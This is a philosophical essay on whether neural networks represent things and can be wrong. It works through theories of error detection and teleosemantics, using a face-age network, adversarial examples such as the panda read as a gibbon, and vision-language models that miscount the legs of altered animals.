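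They suggest that a more advanced controller could compare two independent indicators of speed. Suppose the engine is turning at 100 revolutions a minute, but one gauge slips and reads 80 while the other still reads 100. If the controller tolerates a gap of 5, a gap of 20 indicates that at least one reading is wrong, and the controller can stop relying on them. But if both gauges run off the same belt and the belt slips, both may read 80, leaving no gap for the controller to detect. The check is therefore of little use unless the gauges are independent.

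A harder problem with the two gauges is that the part comparing them is also a pattern detector, since it switches on when their readings differ. Someone who thinks the wrinkle detector cannot be wrong, because it only responds to a pattern, should think the same of the comparing part and of the error units in the salt circuit. Anyone who thinks representation requires error detection therefore has to explain why two pattern detectors and a third that compares them amount to a representation when one alone does not.

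Bielecka and Miłkowski answer that a later mechanism has to use the mismatch in a way that depends on how accurate the reading is, and not merely on the physical properties of the signal that carries it. This is a real difference between the two controllers, but it is a difference in how their parts are organised. It does not show that a reading could not be accurate or inaccurate before the second gauge was installed.

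The checking does not have to be conscious. Bielecka and Miłkowski cite experiments with masked signals, which people do not notice seeing. The signals can still lead people to hold back a response and adapt their behaviour without knowing why. In such cases a mechanism inside the person does the correcting, so the fact that frogs and infants do not reflect on their beliefs is not enough reason to reject the error-detection requirement.

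The first step of Bielecka and Miłkowski's broader argument for representation does not use error detection. In their example, a student called Alice waits for the 9:05 bus to the university, not knowing that the service was cancelled the day before. She fails to get to the university because she has a false belief about the bus, not because she is irrational. That explanation would be just as good if she never learned of the cancellation. Bielecka and Miłkowski bring in sensitivity to error only when they ask how agents learn from mistakes and which mechanisms inside agents represent.

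Bielecka and Miłkowski think that comparison with right answers during training does not make an artificial network's states representations, and that many networks no longer detect discrepancies once training is over. They allow that a network that kept updating its values could track its own accuracy, as in predictive coding, where a system continually compares predictions with incoming signals. A network with fixed weights may be able to do this too, since Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) report that language models can detect their own errors and sometimes correct them without external feedback.

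### The stick that goes on looking bent

Hacohen and Aizawa (2026) reject this requirement in *Error detection is not necessary for representation*. They formulate it as the claim that a state represents something for a system only if the system can detect errors in occurrences of that state. They argue that the requirement is unmotivated, and that it is too strong because theories committed to it cannot accommodate the representations that researchers propose to explain visual illusions.

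A straight stick half in water looks bent, and a natural explanation is that the visual system represents it as bent. The stick still looks bent after you run a hand along it and find that it is straight. As Bielecka and Miłkowski remark in answering a different objection, people cannot normally stop seeing it that way. If the visual system had to be able to detect this error in order to represent the stick as bent, it would seem not to represent it that way, and we would lose the explanation of the illusion.

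Macbeth is a similar case. He recovers in the sense that he decides there is no dagger, but he says he still sees it. Only his judgement has changed, not his visual state. Fodor's example therefore shows a person correcting one state by means of others, while the state that was wrong plays no part in the correction.

Defenders of the requirement can reply that the relevant system is the whole person, who can use touch and judgement to discover errors that her vision cannot detect. This answers the stick example, and it seems the right way to understand the requirement, since hardly anyone thinks that each stage of visual processing must check itself. It also means that a state can represent something even though the part of the system that produces it cannot detect its own errors.

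The reply does not help when the whole creature is simple. Artiga argues that many detectors in animals, plants and bacteria are genuine representations. His examples include mosquitoes that find people by the lactic acid and ammonia in their sweat, crickets that detect bats with a particular neuron, and a plant that closes its leaves on insects when they touch its trigger hairs. On his view, it is not obvious that Bickhard's cell receptors fail to represent. Many biologists would naturally say that a cricket that veers away from a researcher's loudspeaker has mistaken it for a bat, without first asking whether the cricket could discover the mistake.

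The requirement excludes more or fewer creatures depending on what counts as detecting an error. A Venus flytrap reopens about a day after closing if nothing inside keeps touching its hairs. This is a response to a failed action, and on a generous reading of Bickhard's theory it might count as detecting an error. If it does, the requirement is easy to meet, and meeting it reveals little about minds. Otherwise, defenders of the requirement have to explain what the plant lacks without setting a standard that frogs and human vision also fail.

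Another kind of error is hard to detect because of the means of representation. In the chapter *More about Error* (1996), Cummins calls these errors forced, meaning that they are unavoidable given what a scheme of representation can express. Euclidean geometry, for example, cannot capture the structure of physical space, so a creature that could think of space only in Euclidean terms would represent it wrongly. The creature might notice that some of its measurements came out wrong, but it could never identify the mistake, because it could not express the alternative.

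### Possible, detectable or detected

The claim that a representation must be able to be wrong may mean that an error is possible, that some part of the system could in principle detect the error, or, most strictly, that the system does detect it. A walker who takes a rope for a snake, runs away and never comes back to look has made an error that she could have detected but didn't.

| What representing requires | The walker who never looks back | The face network |
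|---|---|---|
| An error is possible | Passes | Passes if something outside it, such as its training, can set a standard |
| Some part of the system could detect the error | Passes, since she could have prodded the rope | Fails, if it only responds to the present picture |
| The system detects the error | Fails | Fails |

The wrinkle argument needs the requirement in the middle row, that the system be able to detect its errors. If error only has to be possible, premise 3 adds nothing, and the case against the network depends on premise 2's claim that history cannot supply a standard. If the system actually has to detect the error, the walker never represented a snake, which is absurd.

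"In principle" then has to be pinned down. If we may add parts to the system, the face network passes, because an engineer could give it a memory and a unit that compares the face before and after washing. So the parts have to stay as they are while the inputs vary. Read in this way, the requirement gives the intended results. The walker passes, and so does the person with an opinion about a dinosaur's colour, because the right evidence would show them their mistakes. The face network fails, because no further photograph could conflict with its earlier output. (Whether every feedforward network is so limited, or whether one could compute an error signal within a single pass, is a separate matter.)

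But the same reading counts against representation in the early stages of human vision, which depend on the rest of the person to detect their errors. If that kind of dependence is allowed, a feedforward network can also depend on a larger system. A robot containing the face network could remember its earlier judgements, wipe the face with a towel and look again. If it discovered that the lines were paint, there would be as much reason to say that the network's "old" state represents age as that the visual state represents a bent stick. Yet the network itself would have the same weights as before and still no feedback connections.

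## Does training give a network a standard it can fail to meet?

A teleosemanticist can answer the wrinkle argument by pointing out that engineers trained the network to report age, so it fails at its task when it classifies a young face as old, whether or not it can detect the error. This reply rejects premise 2, that history cannot supply the standard.

### What training does to a weight

Functions in the teleosemanticists' sense come from past selection, so a damaged organ keeps its function. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joe's pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can no longer secrete any.

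In a network, training takes the place of selection. Suppose an engineer labels photographs of old people 1 and photographs of young people 0, and the network multiplies a score for facial lines by a weight of 0.5. A photograph of an old man scores 0.9 for lines, so the output is 0.45, which is 0.55 too low. The training program squares this gap and adjusts the weight to make the squared gap smaller. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises to about 0.6 and the output to about 0.54. After many steps, the weight is high because responding to lines brought the output closer to the labels.

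*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* treats training as a form of artificial selection, but notes that mutations are random whereas training moves the weights towards lower error. This difference need not trouble teleosemanticists, since few of them restrict functions to those produced by natural selection. Papineau and Dretske allow for functions that come from learning, and the philosopher Justin Garson accepts any process that retains some things and discards others as a source of functions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that a theory that appealed only to evolution would have more difficulty with trained networks. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that teleological theories might use correlations in the environment where a system learned.

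### Four theories and a painted face

Suppose a classifier is trained on photographs paired with birth dates, and none of the photographs show anyone in stage make-up. One of its units switches on for old faces, but also for a young face with painted wrinkles. Whether the unit has made a mistake depends on what function training gave it, and teleosemanticists disagree about that.

For Dretske, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Suppose the unit came on for 1,000 training photographs, all of lined faces, and that 980 of the people were old and 20 were young but sun-damaged. Given that the unit was on, the probability that the person was old was 0.98 and the probability that the face was lined was 1. Dretske's strict notion of indication requires a probability of 1, so the unit indicated lines, and it is right about the painted face. If he accepts a lower probability,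 "old" and "lined" are both candidates, and he needs some other way to choose between them. *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner, 2022) argues that Dretske's theory faces this dilemma generally.

To address part of this problem, Dretske proposed in 1986 that a creature represents a distant feature, rather than the nearby signs of it, only if it can keep learning new ways to detect that feature. A classifier that has stopped learning fails this condition, though Dretske later seems to have dropped it as a general requirement.

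For Millikan, a signal means whatever had to be true for the mechanisms that use it to do their job in the way that caused them to be preserved. The frog's prey-catching system fed its ancestors only when there was food in front of them, so the frog's signal means "frog food", and it is wrong when a pellet sets it off. In the classifier, the later layers use the unit's signal to produce a birth date, and in training this worked when the person was old. The unit's signal therefore means "old", and it is wrong about the painted face.

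Karen Neander looks instead at what a system was selected for responding to. A frog's eyes and brain cannot detect nutritional value, so its signal means something like "small, dark and moving". The network's unit is a different case, because ageing makes a face lined, whereas being nutritious does not make a fly small and dark. When a system responds to several links in one causal chain, Neander picks the more distant link if responding to the nearer one was a means of responding to it. Training rewarded responses to lines as a means of responding to age, so on her theory too the unit seems to represent age rather than lines, and its response to the painted face seems to be an error.

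Neander and Millikan would disagree about a network that had found a shortcut. Suppose most of the old people in the training set had sat for the same camera, which gave its pictures a yellow tint, and the unit had learned to respond to the tint. Neander would presumably say that the unit means "yellowish", since age did not cause the tint. Millikan would presumably say that it means "old". Their theories differ in the same way about the philosopher Paul Pietroski's imaginary kimu, creatures that climb a hill every morning because they enjoy seeing red, and so escape predators they know nothing about. On Neander's theory, the state that red sets off in them means "red", while on Millikan's it means that the place is free of predators.

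Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory fits trained networks most easily. In his terms, a system has a task function when it robustly produces some outcome across a range of inputs and conditions, and a process such as natural selection or learning has stabilised that outcome. The system must also contain components whose relations to the world help it succeed, for instance by carrying information. The classifier gives roughly correct birth dates for many different faces, training stabilised this, and the unit helps by carrying information about age. The painted face then counts as an error. In a reply to critics, Shea hypothesises that task functions determine which outputs count as successes, at least in many central cases in cognitive science.

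### The panda and the gibbon

In *The physics of representation*, Poldrack (2020) makes the teleosemantic point with a real error. Researchers can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that people do not notice, yet a network classifies it as a gibbon. Such pictures, called adversarial examples, raise the disjunction problem because the network's "gibbon" state might mean "gibbon, or altered image that sets off this state", in which case the classification would be correct.

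Poldrack thinks we can avoid this problem for networks because we know what function they were trained to perform. They were trained to minimise errors in classifying pictures of objects, and by that standard calling a panda a gibbon is an error. He also describes how the error happens. The network assigns each picture a position in a space of internal activity, and training gathers the gibbons into one region. Altering the panda picture moves it into that region.

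The training program only added up errors on the training images. If none of those images was an altered panda, a state that means "gibbon" and one that means "gibbon or altered panda" would have had the same total error, so the objective alone doesn't settle which of the two the state means. A teleosemanticist can add that the network's "gibbon" answers scored well in training because the animals were gibbons, and that altered pandas are not part of the content because they contributed nothing to that success.

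This deals with things that were absent from training, but not with patterns that were there all along. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial alterations often exploit patterns that really do predict the label. They call any number computed from an image a feature. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

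E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it still does so after someone has made the most damaging small change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose the label y is +1 for gibbons and −1 for pandas, and f(x) measures some faint texture in photograph x. Over ordinary photographs, y · f(x) averages 0.5, so the texture is a useful clue. If an invisible change can shift every photograph's score by 1 in the wrong direction, the average falls to −0.5, so the texture is not robust.

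To test whether networks rely on such clues, Ilyas and colleagues took a photograph of, for example, a dog, altered it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and relabelled it "cat". They did this for a whole training set, which then looked mislabelled to people. They trained new networks on this set and tested them on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
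|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same new label for every image of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10%. The last row is the most telling. If every dog had the label "cat", a network that learned from visible shapes would call real dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. To reach 43.7%, it must have learned from the invisible alterations, and the patterns in them must also occur in real photographs of cats. (In the random version, some visible clues leaked through, but the researcher Gabriel Goh found that these could account for only a small amount of accuracy.)

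On this reading, the network that calls the panda a gibbon has detected a pattern that really is associated with gibbons. Ilyas and colleagues observe that, for a classifier, a tail or an ear is no more natural a feature to use than any other equally predictive one. This sounds much like the argument that the wrinkle detector was right about the wrinkles.

This finding doesn't show that Poldrack is wrong about the output, because the correct label for the altered photograph is still "panda", and a usually reliable clue can lead to a wrong answer. The finding is more relevant to the units inside the network, because it makes it plausible that some of them stand for a pattern rather than an animal.

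Even a unit that stands for a pattern can be wrong. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that their explanation might not cover every adversarial example, and cited work by Preetum Nakkiran, who had made alterations that fool a network without containing any useful pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. If a bug activates the "gibbon" unit, neither a gibbon nor the usual gibbon pattern is there. Similarly, a frog with a damaged thalamus may snap at an experimenter's hand. On Neander's theory, its signal is then false even if it means only "small, dark and moving".

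*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the invisible patterns are. It proposes that a pattern should count as useful only if it also helps networks trained in other ways, since a pattern that helps only networks trained on labelled examples might be a product of that kind of training.

### What the face network was trained to do

Poldrack's reply depends on the network's having been trained to classify the thing in question. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya introduce the painted face while discussing the network of Higgins and colleagues, which was not trained to classify faces at all. It learned to rebuild photographs, and its training minimised

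reconstruction error + β × penalty

Only the first term matters for make-up. Suppose a pixel on a painted line has a brightness of 0.3 and the clean skin around it has a brightness of 0.8. If the network reproduces the line exactly, the squared error at that pixel is 0. If it draws the woman's real, smooth forehead, the error is (0.8 − 0.3)², or 0.25. Leaving out the make-up would therefore be a mistake by the network's own objective.

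Millikan's question about what made a signal useful leads to the same conclusion. The unit that raters labelled "age" helped in training when it made the rebuilt face look as old as the face in the photograph, whatever the person's actual age. So if training sets the standard, this network can be wrong about how a face looks but not about how old the person is.

Other networks could respond to the painted face in the same way and yet be wrong, because they had a different objective:

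| What the network learned to do | Right answer for a painted 25-year-old | Is "old" an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the photograph | The same picture, lines included | No |
| Match people's guesses from the photograph | "Old", if the make-up would fool them | No |
| Match birth dates | 25 | Yes |

Even by a teleosemantic standard, therefore, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya are right that the network they cite makes no mistake about age. That reason does not apply to the network in the bottom row.

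Even if training sets a standard for the network's output, it does not automatically set one for each unit inside. Training adjusts every weight, but only according to its effect on the final error. Suppose unit A switches on for lines or freckles, unit B switches on for freckles, and the output is A minus B. For a young face with freckles, both units are 1 and the output is 0, which is correct. A researcher who had labelled A the "age unit" would think it had made a mistake, although it had responded as training shaped it to.

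The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function because pumping explains why selection preserved hearts. Similarly, to find out what a unit is for, a researcher would need to know which of its effects reduced the error during training, not just which pictures activate it.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a further difficulty for teleosemantics, which explains what a state means within a system that already makes organised use of such states, and so cannot also explain how that organisation came about. In a network that starts from random weights, the units and the later layers that use them develop together. Millikan's question applies only once the later layers use the units in a stable way, which may be quite late in training.

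### Can the past matter now?

Bickhard objects to all these theories on the grounds that history has no causal power in the present. The table strengthens this objection, because two units with the same weights, in different networks, would differ in whether they were right about the painted face.

Dretske's reply, as Buckner presents it, distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. The painted lines trigger the classifier's unit. The structuring cause is the correlation between lines and early birth dates in training, which made activity in that unit lead to the output "old". Similarly, pressing a switch makes a lamp come on, and an electrician's work last year explains why that switch controls that lamp.

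This answers the charge that history explains nothing, but it is less effective against Bickhard's demand that a standard make a difference to what the system does now. Once wired, the lamp would work just as well if the electrician had never existed. Teleosemanticists have to say that a standard can apply to a system without affecting what it does now, which Bickhard disputes.

Standard teleosemantic theories also have odd consequences for duplicates. The best-known example is Swampman, an exact copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson and the human counterpart of Millikan's lion. Swampman has no beliefs on these theories, although Davidson's family could not tell the two apart. Millikan and Neander accept this and think our intuitions are mistaken. They compare the case to water. People could once imagine water that wasn't H₂O, although such water was never possible. Papineau replies that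 even if Swampman could have beliefs, teleosemantics is a theory about what beliefs are in the actual world. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Shea concedes that Swampman would have no settled content at first. But he also allows functions to be grounded in past contributions to survival, so Swampman could presumably acquire content by living for a while.

Cao's *Can Swampmodels have Inner Representations?* raises the same question about AI models. The question is less troubling for them than it first appears. If a random number generator happened to produce a good age classifier, somebody would have to test it to find out. An engineer who then kept it because it guessed ages well would have selected it for that ability, at least in Garson's broad sense. A copy of a trained network is not a Swampman either, because its weights result from the original's training.

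Some teleosemanticists avoid the problem by giving up historical functions. Bence Nanay, for example, holds that a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness. But a face classifier does not survive or reproduce, so its fitness would have to mean its usefulness to the people who run it.

A harder objection to avoid is that the classifier's standard already comes from people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory meant to explain how anything comes to be about anything cannot appeal to functions that depend on minds. Natural selection meets this condition, but birth-date labels do not, since somebody had to record the dates and match them to the photographs. A standard that comes from people is good enough for an engineer who wants to know whether the classifier is wrong about a face, but not for a philosopher who wants to know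 where representation comes from.

### Errors that future learning would correct

Buckner's theory excludes networks trained on labels for much the same reason. If a programmer supplies the right answers, the programmer is setting the standard that a theory of content is supposed to explain. Buckner looks instead at systems that predict their own inputs and learn from the errors in their predictions. On his forward-looking theory, a state represents whatever in the system's environment it would most probably come to indicate better if this learning revised it.

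In Buckner's example, a plastic decoy activates a system's "duck" state. The system has already learned to associate ducks with quacking, feathers and floating, so it predicts a quack. When no quack comes, it revises the state, perhaps by giving more weight to quacking, without being told whether a duck was there. Revisions that reduce prediction error tend to last, and since the features of real ducks reliably occur together, the state gradually becomes a better detector of ducks. Buckner concludes that the state meant "duck" all along, even when the decoy activated it. Similarly, when his three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty, he says her concept already meant "cat", because further learning would make it track cats.

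The system calculates each error from its current predictions and inputs, so the future does not affect the present. The theory also suggests experiments. Buckner and two colleagues trained ravens to use a peephole to find food that an experimenter had hidden. When the ravens later hid their own food near an open peephole, they guarded it as if they were being watched, although they could see no other bird. Buckner takes this as evidence that ravens represent seeing, and not merely the direction of another bird's gaze, because they had added a new cue to the ones they already used.

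Buckner's requirement is stricter than Bielecka and Miłkowski's, since a system must be disposed to revise its states as well as detect its errors. A frog that would go on snapping at pellets forever does not have this kind of content, and neither does a classifier with fixed weights. Buckner allows that simpler kinds of content may come from evolution or basic learning, so the classifier might still represent something like lines. If it kept learning by prediction and often met people who washed their wrinkles off, its "old" state could come to mean more than lines.

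The theory still faces some difficulties with history. Since content depends on which revisions are likely, two identical networks could represent different things if one worked in a theatre and the other in a passport office. Future revisions also have no more effect on today's output than completed training does. But a learning system already has a mechanism for correcting itself, which gives Buckner a better answer to Bickhard than Dretske has.

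During training, each of the two face networks meets part of Buckner's requirement. The classifier is corrected about age, but by labels that people supplied. The network of Higgins and colleagues is corrected by comparison with its own input, but only about how faces look. A network that learned to predict the next frames of a video would come closer to meeting both parts, provided some videos showed actors taking off their make-up.

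## Are wrinkles really in plain sight?

Premise 4 of the wrinkle argument is that a feedforward network only responds to patterns. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya suppose that the face network has learned what age looks like, "perhaps just wrinkliness and longer ear lobes". They write that wrinkliness is not hidden, because it is either there "in plain sight" or it is not. But a wrinkle is a fold in the skin, which a camera does not record.

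### Brightness, skin and age

A camera records how much light reaches it from each direction. For a patch of skin, this depends on how much light falls on the patch and what share of it the surface reflects:

brightness = reflectance × illumination

Suppose smooth skin reflects 0.8 of the light that reaches it, and a lamp lights it at a strength of 1. Its brightness in the photograph is 0.8. The bottom of a wrinkle is the same skin, but the lamp stands to one side and the edge of the fold blocks most of the light. Only 0.375 gets in, so the brightness there is 0.8 × 0.375, or 0.3. A line of brown make-up on smooth skin gets the full light but reflects only 0.3 of it, so its pixels have the same brightness as those of the wrinkle.

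The word "wrinkles" therefore covers a pattern of brightness in the image and folds in the skin, and people also treat it as a sign of a third thing, the person's age. All three can come apart:

| Face | Dark lines in the photograph | Folds in the skin | Old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old man, lamp to one side | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Old man, lamp straight ahead | Few | Yes | Yes |
| Young farmer with sun-damaged skin | Yes | Yes | No |
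| Young woman with painted wrinkles | Yes | No | No |

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya conclude that the network "correctly indicated the presence of wrinkles" on the painted face. But the face has paint on it, not wrinkles. If the network's state stands for wrinkles, it is wrong about the woman's skin, whatever it indicates about her age.

Folds also seem to count as hidden by Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya's own definition of a latent structure, since a fold has many properties that a single photograph doesn't show. It deepens when the person frowns, can be felt with a fingertip, and doesn't wash off.

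The example of the two coloured balls has the same problem, because a white ball under a red lamp can send the camera nearly the same light as a red ball under a white lamp. Classifying the ball as red therefore requires a guess about the lamp.

### The retreat to brightness

A defender of premise 4 can drop the word "wrinkle" and say that the network responds only to thin dark lines in the image. The painted face has those lines, so on this view the network has made no mistake.

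This description is right for some units. Saying that an edge unit represents surfaces, when it only compares two neighbouring pixels, adds nothing. But without some limit, one could fall back on this description for anything that sees.

If we may always redescribe a visual state as a report on the pattern that triggered it, every illusion becomes an accurate report on the state of someone's eyes. When the walker mistakes a rope for a snake, the rope casts a coiled shape on her retina, and her visual system would have reported that shape correctly. The half-submerged stick casts a bent image, which her visual system would also have reported correctly.

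The defender can answer that the walker is different because she can prod the rope and find out what it is. But this appeals to premise 3, the demand that a system be able to discover its own errors. If this ability is what separates her from the network, premise 4 adds nothing to the argument. The complaint is then that the network cannot check its guesses, and it could still make guesses without being able to check them.

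### What stays the same when the light changes

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge offers a way to tell when the retreat is fair. He distinguishes perception from sensory registration, in which a state merely varies with the stimulation that reaches the senses. On his account, perception differs in having perceptual constancy, the capacity to pick out the same property of a thing while the stimulation it produces varies a great deal.

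Lightness is a standard example. Suppose a lump of coal reflects 5% of the light that hits it and a sheet of paper reflects 80%. The coal lies in sunlight of strength 100 and the paper in shade of strength 5, so the coal sends 5 units of light towards the eye and the paper sends 4. People still see the coal as black and the paper as white. This reverses the order of the amounts of light at the retina, so we cannot redescribe the visual state as a correct report of those amounts.

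The same test applies to a network. Suppose an experimenter photographs a face with real folds and a face with painted lines, each with the lamp first at the side and then in front, and records two units:

| Photograph | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Real folds, lamp at the side | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Real folds, lamp in front | 0 | 1.1 |
| Painted lines, lamp at the side | 1.1 | 0 |
| Painted lines, lamp in front | 1.1 | 0 |

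The retreat is fair for Unit A, which follows the dark lines. But Unit B follows the folds, since it stays on when the lamp moves and the dark lines fade, and stays off for painted lines that look much like real ones.

A unit could do what B does with a single photograph, because folds leave other traces in the image. The side of a fold that faces the lamp is a little brighter than the skin around it, and the shading on the forehead has to agree with the shadow under the nose. Ordinary make-up doesn't reproduce these details. But an artist who painted in the highlights as well could switch B on with a smooth forehead, and B would then be mistaken about the skin.

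B is still a fixed function of the pixels, so some set of images switches it on, and we could call membership in that set a "pattern". But it is hard to describe what those images have in common without mentioning that folded skin tends to produce them.

Burge's test can show that a state is not about the image, but it doesn't show which of the remaining candidates the state is about. A unit that ignores the position of the lamp might stand for folds or for age, and something else, such as what training rewarded, has to determine which. The painted woman has neither, so the unit is wrong about her in either case. Burge does not require a perceiver to be able to notice its own errors, and he attributes perception to some insects and spiders. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya would not accept his whole theory, but to keep premise 4 they would still need an answer to the example of the coal and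 the paper.

### What an age estimate is an estimate of

We need experiments to find out what a particular network responds to, and it may be nothing its makers had in mind. Freiesleben cites a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Snow is still something in the world, though, and if a white sheet had the same effect on that network, we would again have to decide whether the network had mistaken the sheet for snow or correctly detected whiteness.

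Freiesleben also explains what training aims at in a case like age. If the training program penalises the squared difference between the network's output and the right answer, the best possible output for a photograph x is the conditional expectation E[Y | X = x]. Here Y is age, so this is the average age of all the people whose photographs would look like x. Suppose that of every 100 people who would produce the painted woman's photograph, 99 are 70 years old and one is a 25-year-old in make-up. The best output is

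0.99 × 70 + 0.01 × 25 = 69.55

This is exactly right as an average and 44.55 years too high for her.

A defender who replies that the network reports the average age of people who look like this gives up the claim that it reports only what is in the image. That average depends on the people in the training data, and nobody can see it in a photograph. It is also an odd account of what the output is for, since training compared each output with one person's age, and anyone who uses such a network wants to know about the person in the photograph.

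Websites now use such networks to keep children out. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) gives a mean error of 3.08 years, as recorded by NIST, the US standards institute. The painted face also has a real counterpart. Internet Matters, a British organisation, surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents. One mother had caught her 12-year-old son drawing a moustache on himself with an eyebrow pencil, and the age check passed him as 15 (Euronews, 2026). Other families also said the trick worked, according to Fortune (2026).

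These stories are weaker evidence than they seem. The check overestimated the boy's age by three years, which is about the average error, so it might have judged him to be 15 even without the pencil. To show that the pencil made the difference, someone would have had to scan him with and without it. The AVP Association's *Response to Internet Matters report* points out that the stories of drawn-on moustaches come only from families in focus groups. The association is right about this, although it represents companies that sell age checks.

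The association's defence of the technology is also relevant to premise 4. It argues that credible "liveness detection", which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera, should not be fooled by a drawn moustache or a cartoon character, and that a system that is fooled has been badly deployed. The association therefore treats being fooled as a failure, and a company could hardly defend its product by pointing out that there really was a dark patch above the boy's lip.

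FaceAge, which Bontempi and colleagues described in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, is meant to estimate biological age, or roughly how far the body has aged, which is still further from the pixels. They trained a network on photographs of people presumed healthy, labelled with their ages, and then ran it on photographs of cancer patients. On average, its estimates were about five years above the patients' real ages, and patients who looked older tended to have worse survival. The researchers did not treat the five-year gap as a mistake, because they took the output as an estimate of biological age rather than calendar age.

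So the same output can be wrong about a patient's chronological age and still be informative about their health. The link with survival shows that the network picks up something about the patient as well as the picture, but it doesn't show constancy. Harsh lighting might add years to a healthy person's estimate, and only a test that varied the lighting would show whether it did.

### Four legs on a five-legged dog

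The face network's supposed limitation is that it responds to what is visible and assumes nothing more. Networks that answer questions about pictures often have the opposite problem. These vision-language models join a vision encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers, to a language model that produces the answer. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed five of these models pictures of 91 familiar animals with an extra leg (23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five) and asked how many legs each animal had.

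The models answered correctly 2.12% of the time. The test also covered altered logos, flags, chess sets, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids, and average accuracy over all seven subjects was 17.05%. All five models had scored 100% on unaltered pictures of the familiar subjects. In 75.70% of cases the models gave the answer that would have been right for the normal version, such as three stripes for an Adidas logo with four, so most of the wrong answers were not random miscounts.

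The extra legs were clear enough for the models to detect, but the models' answers did not reflect them. Vo and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate model that reads a property off a network's internal activity, on the output of the vision encoders. It got the legs right 95.26% of the time.

Later models do better, but the problem has not gone away. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, made 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. They tested 16 models, mostly with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and also asked people, who saw each picture for a few seconds. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) used altered pictures on two models from 2025. The studies used different pictures and questions, so the useful comparison is across each row:

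| Study | Who answered | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | Average of five models | 100% | 17.05% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There*, counting | GPT-5 | 93.2% | 15.1% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There*, counting | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.1% | 19.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
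| Alzahrani and colleagues | People | 98.9% | 97.5% |

The effect also depends on what the pictures show. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, GPT-5 scored higher on altered industrial pictures (85.1%) than on normal ones (72.6%).

*BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) reports scores for newer models on 128 questions from Vo's benchmark. GPT-6 Luna got 50.8%, Claude Haiku 5.5 got 62.8% and the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B got 74.7%. None of these is its maker's largest model. Zhang and colleagues then raised Qwen's score to 91.1% by changing its weights so that it takes a closer view of the picture and follows a procedure for counting. They developed the method on other questions from the same benchmark, so the gain on unfamiliar kinds of picture may be smaller. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared six systems. GPT-6 Astra, one of the largest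 models, led them and scored 82.7% on visual counting, against 94.0% for people.

Several experiments suggest that recognising the animal causes the models' errors. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, accuracy hardly changed, so the name was not the cause. When they blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which made the animal harder to recognise, accuracy on altered pictures rose by 4.3 percentage points. Warning the models that some pictures had been altered also added 4.3 points, and step-by-step reasoning added 3.8 in the four models they tried it on. These gains are small compared with the 48-point gap between models and people.

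Worked examples in the prompt may also help. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes models that answer that a three-legged peacock has two legs. Adding examples shifted the models' attention from the peacock to its legs, and the paper argues that a model whose answer improves in this way could already count them. A year earlier, Vo and colleagues had found no benefit from such examples, and some of the models they tested gave responses questioning whether the examples were genuine.

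### An expectation without a check

These errors don't look like correct reports of a visible pattern, because the fifth leg is in plain sight and the model still answers "four". A defender of premise 4 can say that the model has detected a dog-like pattern of fur and ears, and that "four" is the output that goes with it. This is a plausible explanation of what causes the answer, and the blurring experiment supports it, but it doesn't make the answer right. If "four" merely meant "dog-like picture", it would be a strange coincidence that the same models give the right number for so many parts of so many normal things.

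Missing parts are even harder to explain on this view. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models gave the usual number 64–67% of the time when a part had been removed, compared with 22–36% when one had been added. A model that gives a three-legged dog four legs has counted a leg that isn't in the image. In everyday photographs this is sensible, since a dog seen from the side often has one leg hidden behind another. The answer "four" is then true of the dog, although only three legs are visible. It is therefore natural to take the answer as being about the dog, and as based on the model having learned in training that dogs have four legs.

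In an example from photo restoration, Rasheed and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, working with an image generator, brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley. In the result, four pins had become five and pins had appeared in an empty lane. A properly lit photograph of the same scene showed that the added pins were not there. The system had filled the dark areas with what you would expect to find in a bowling alley.

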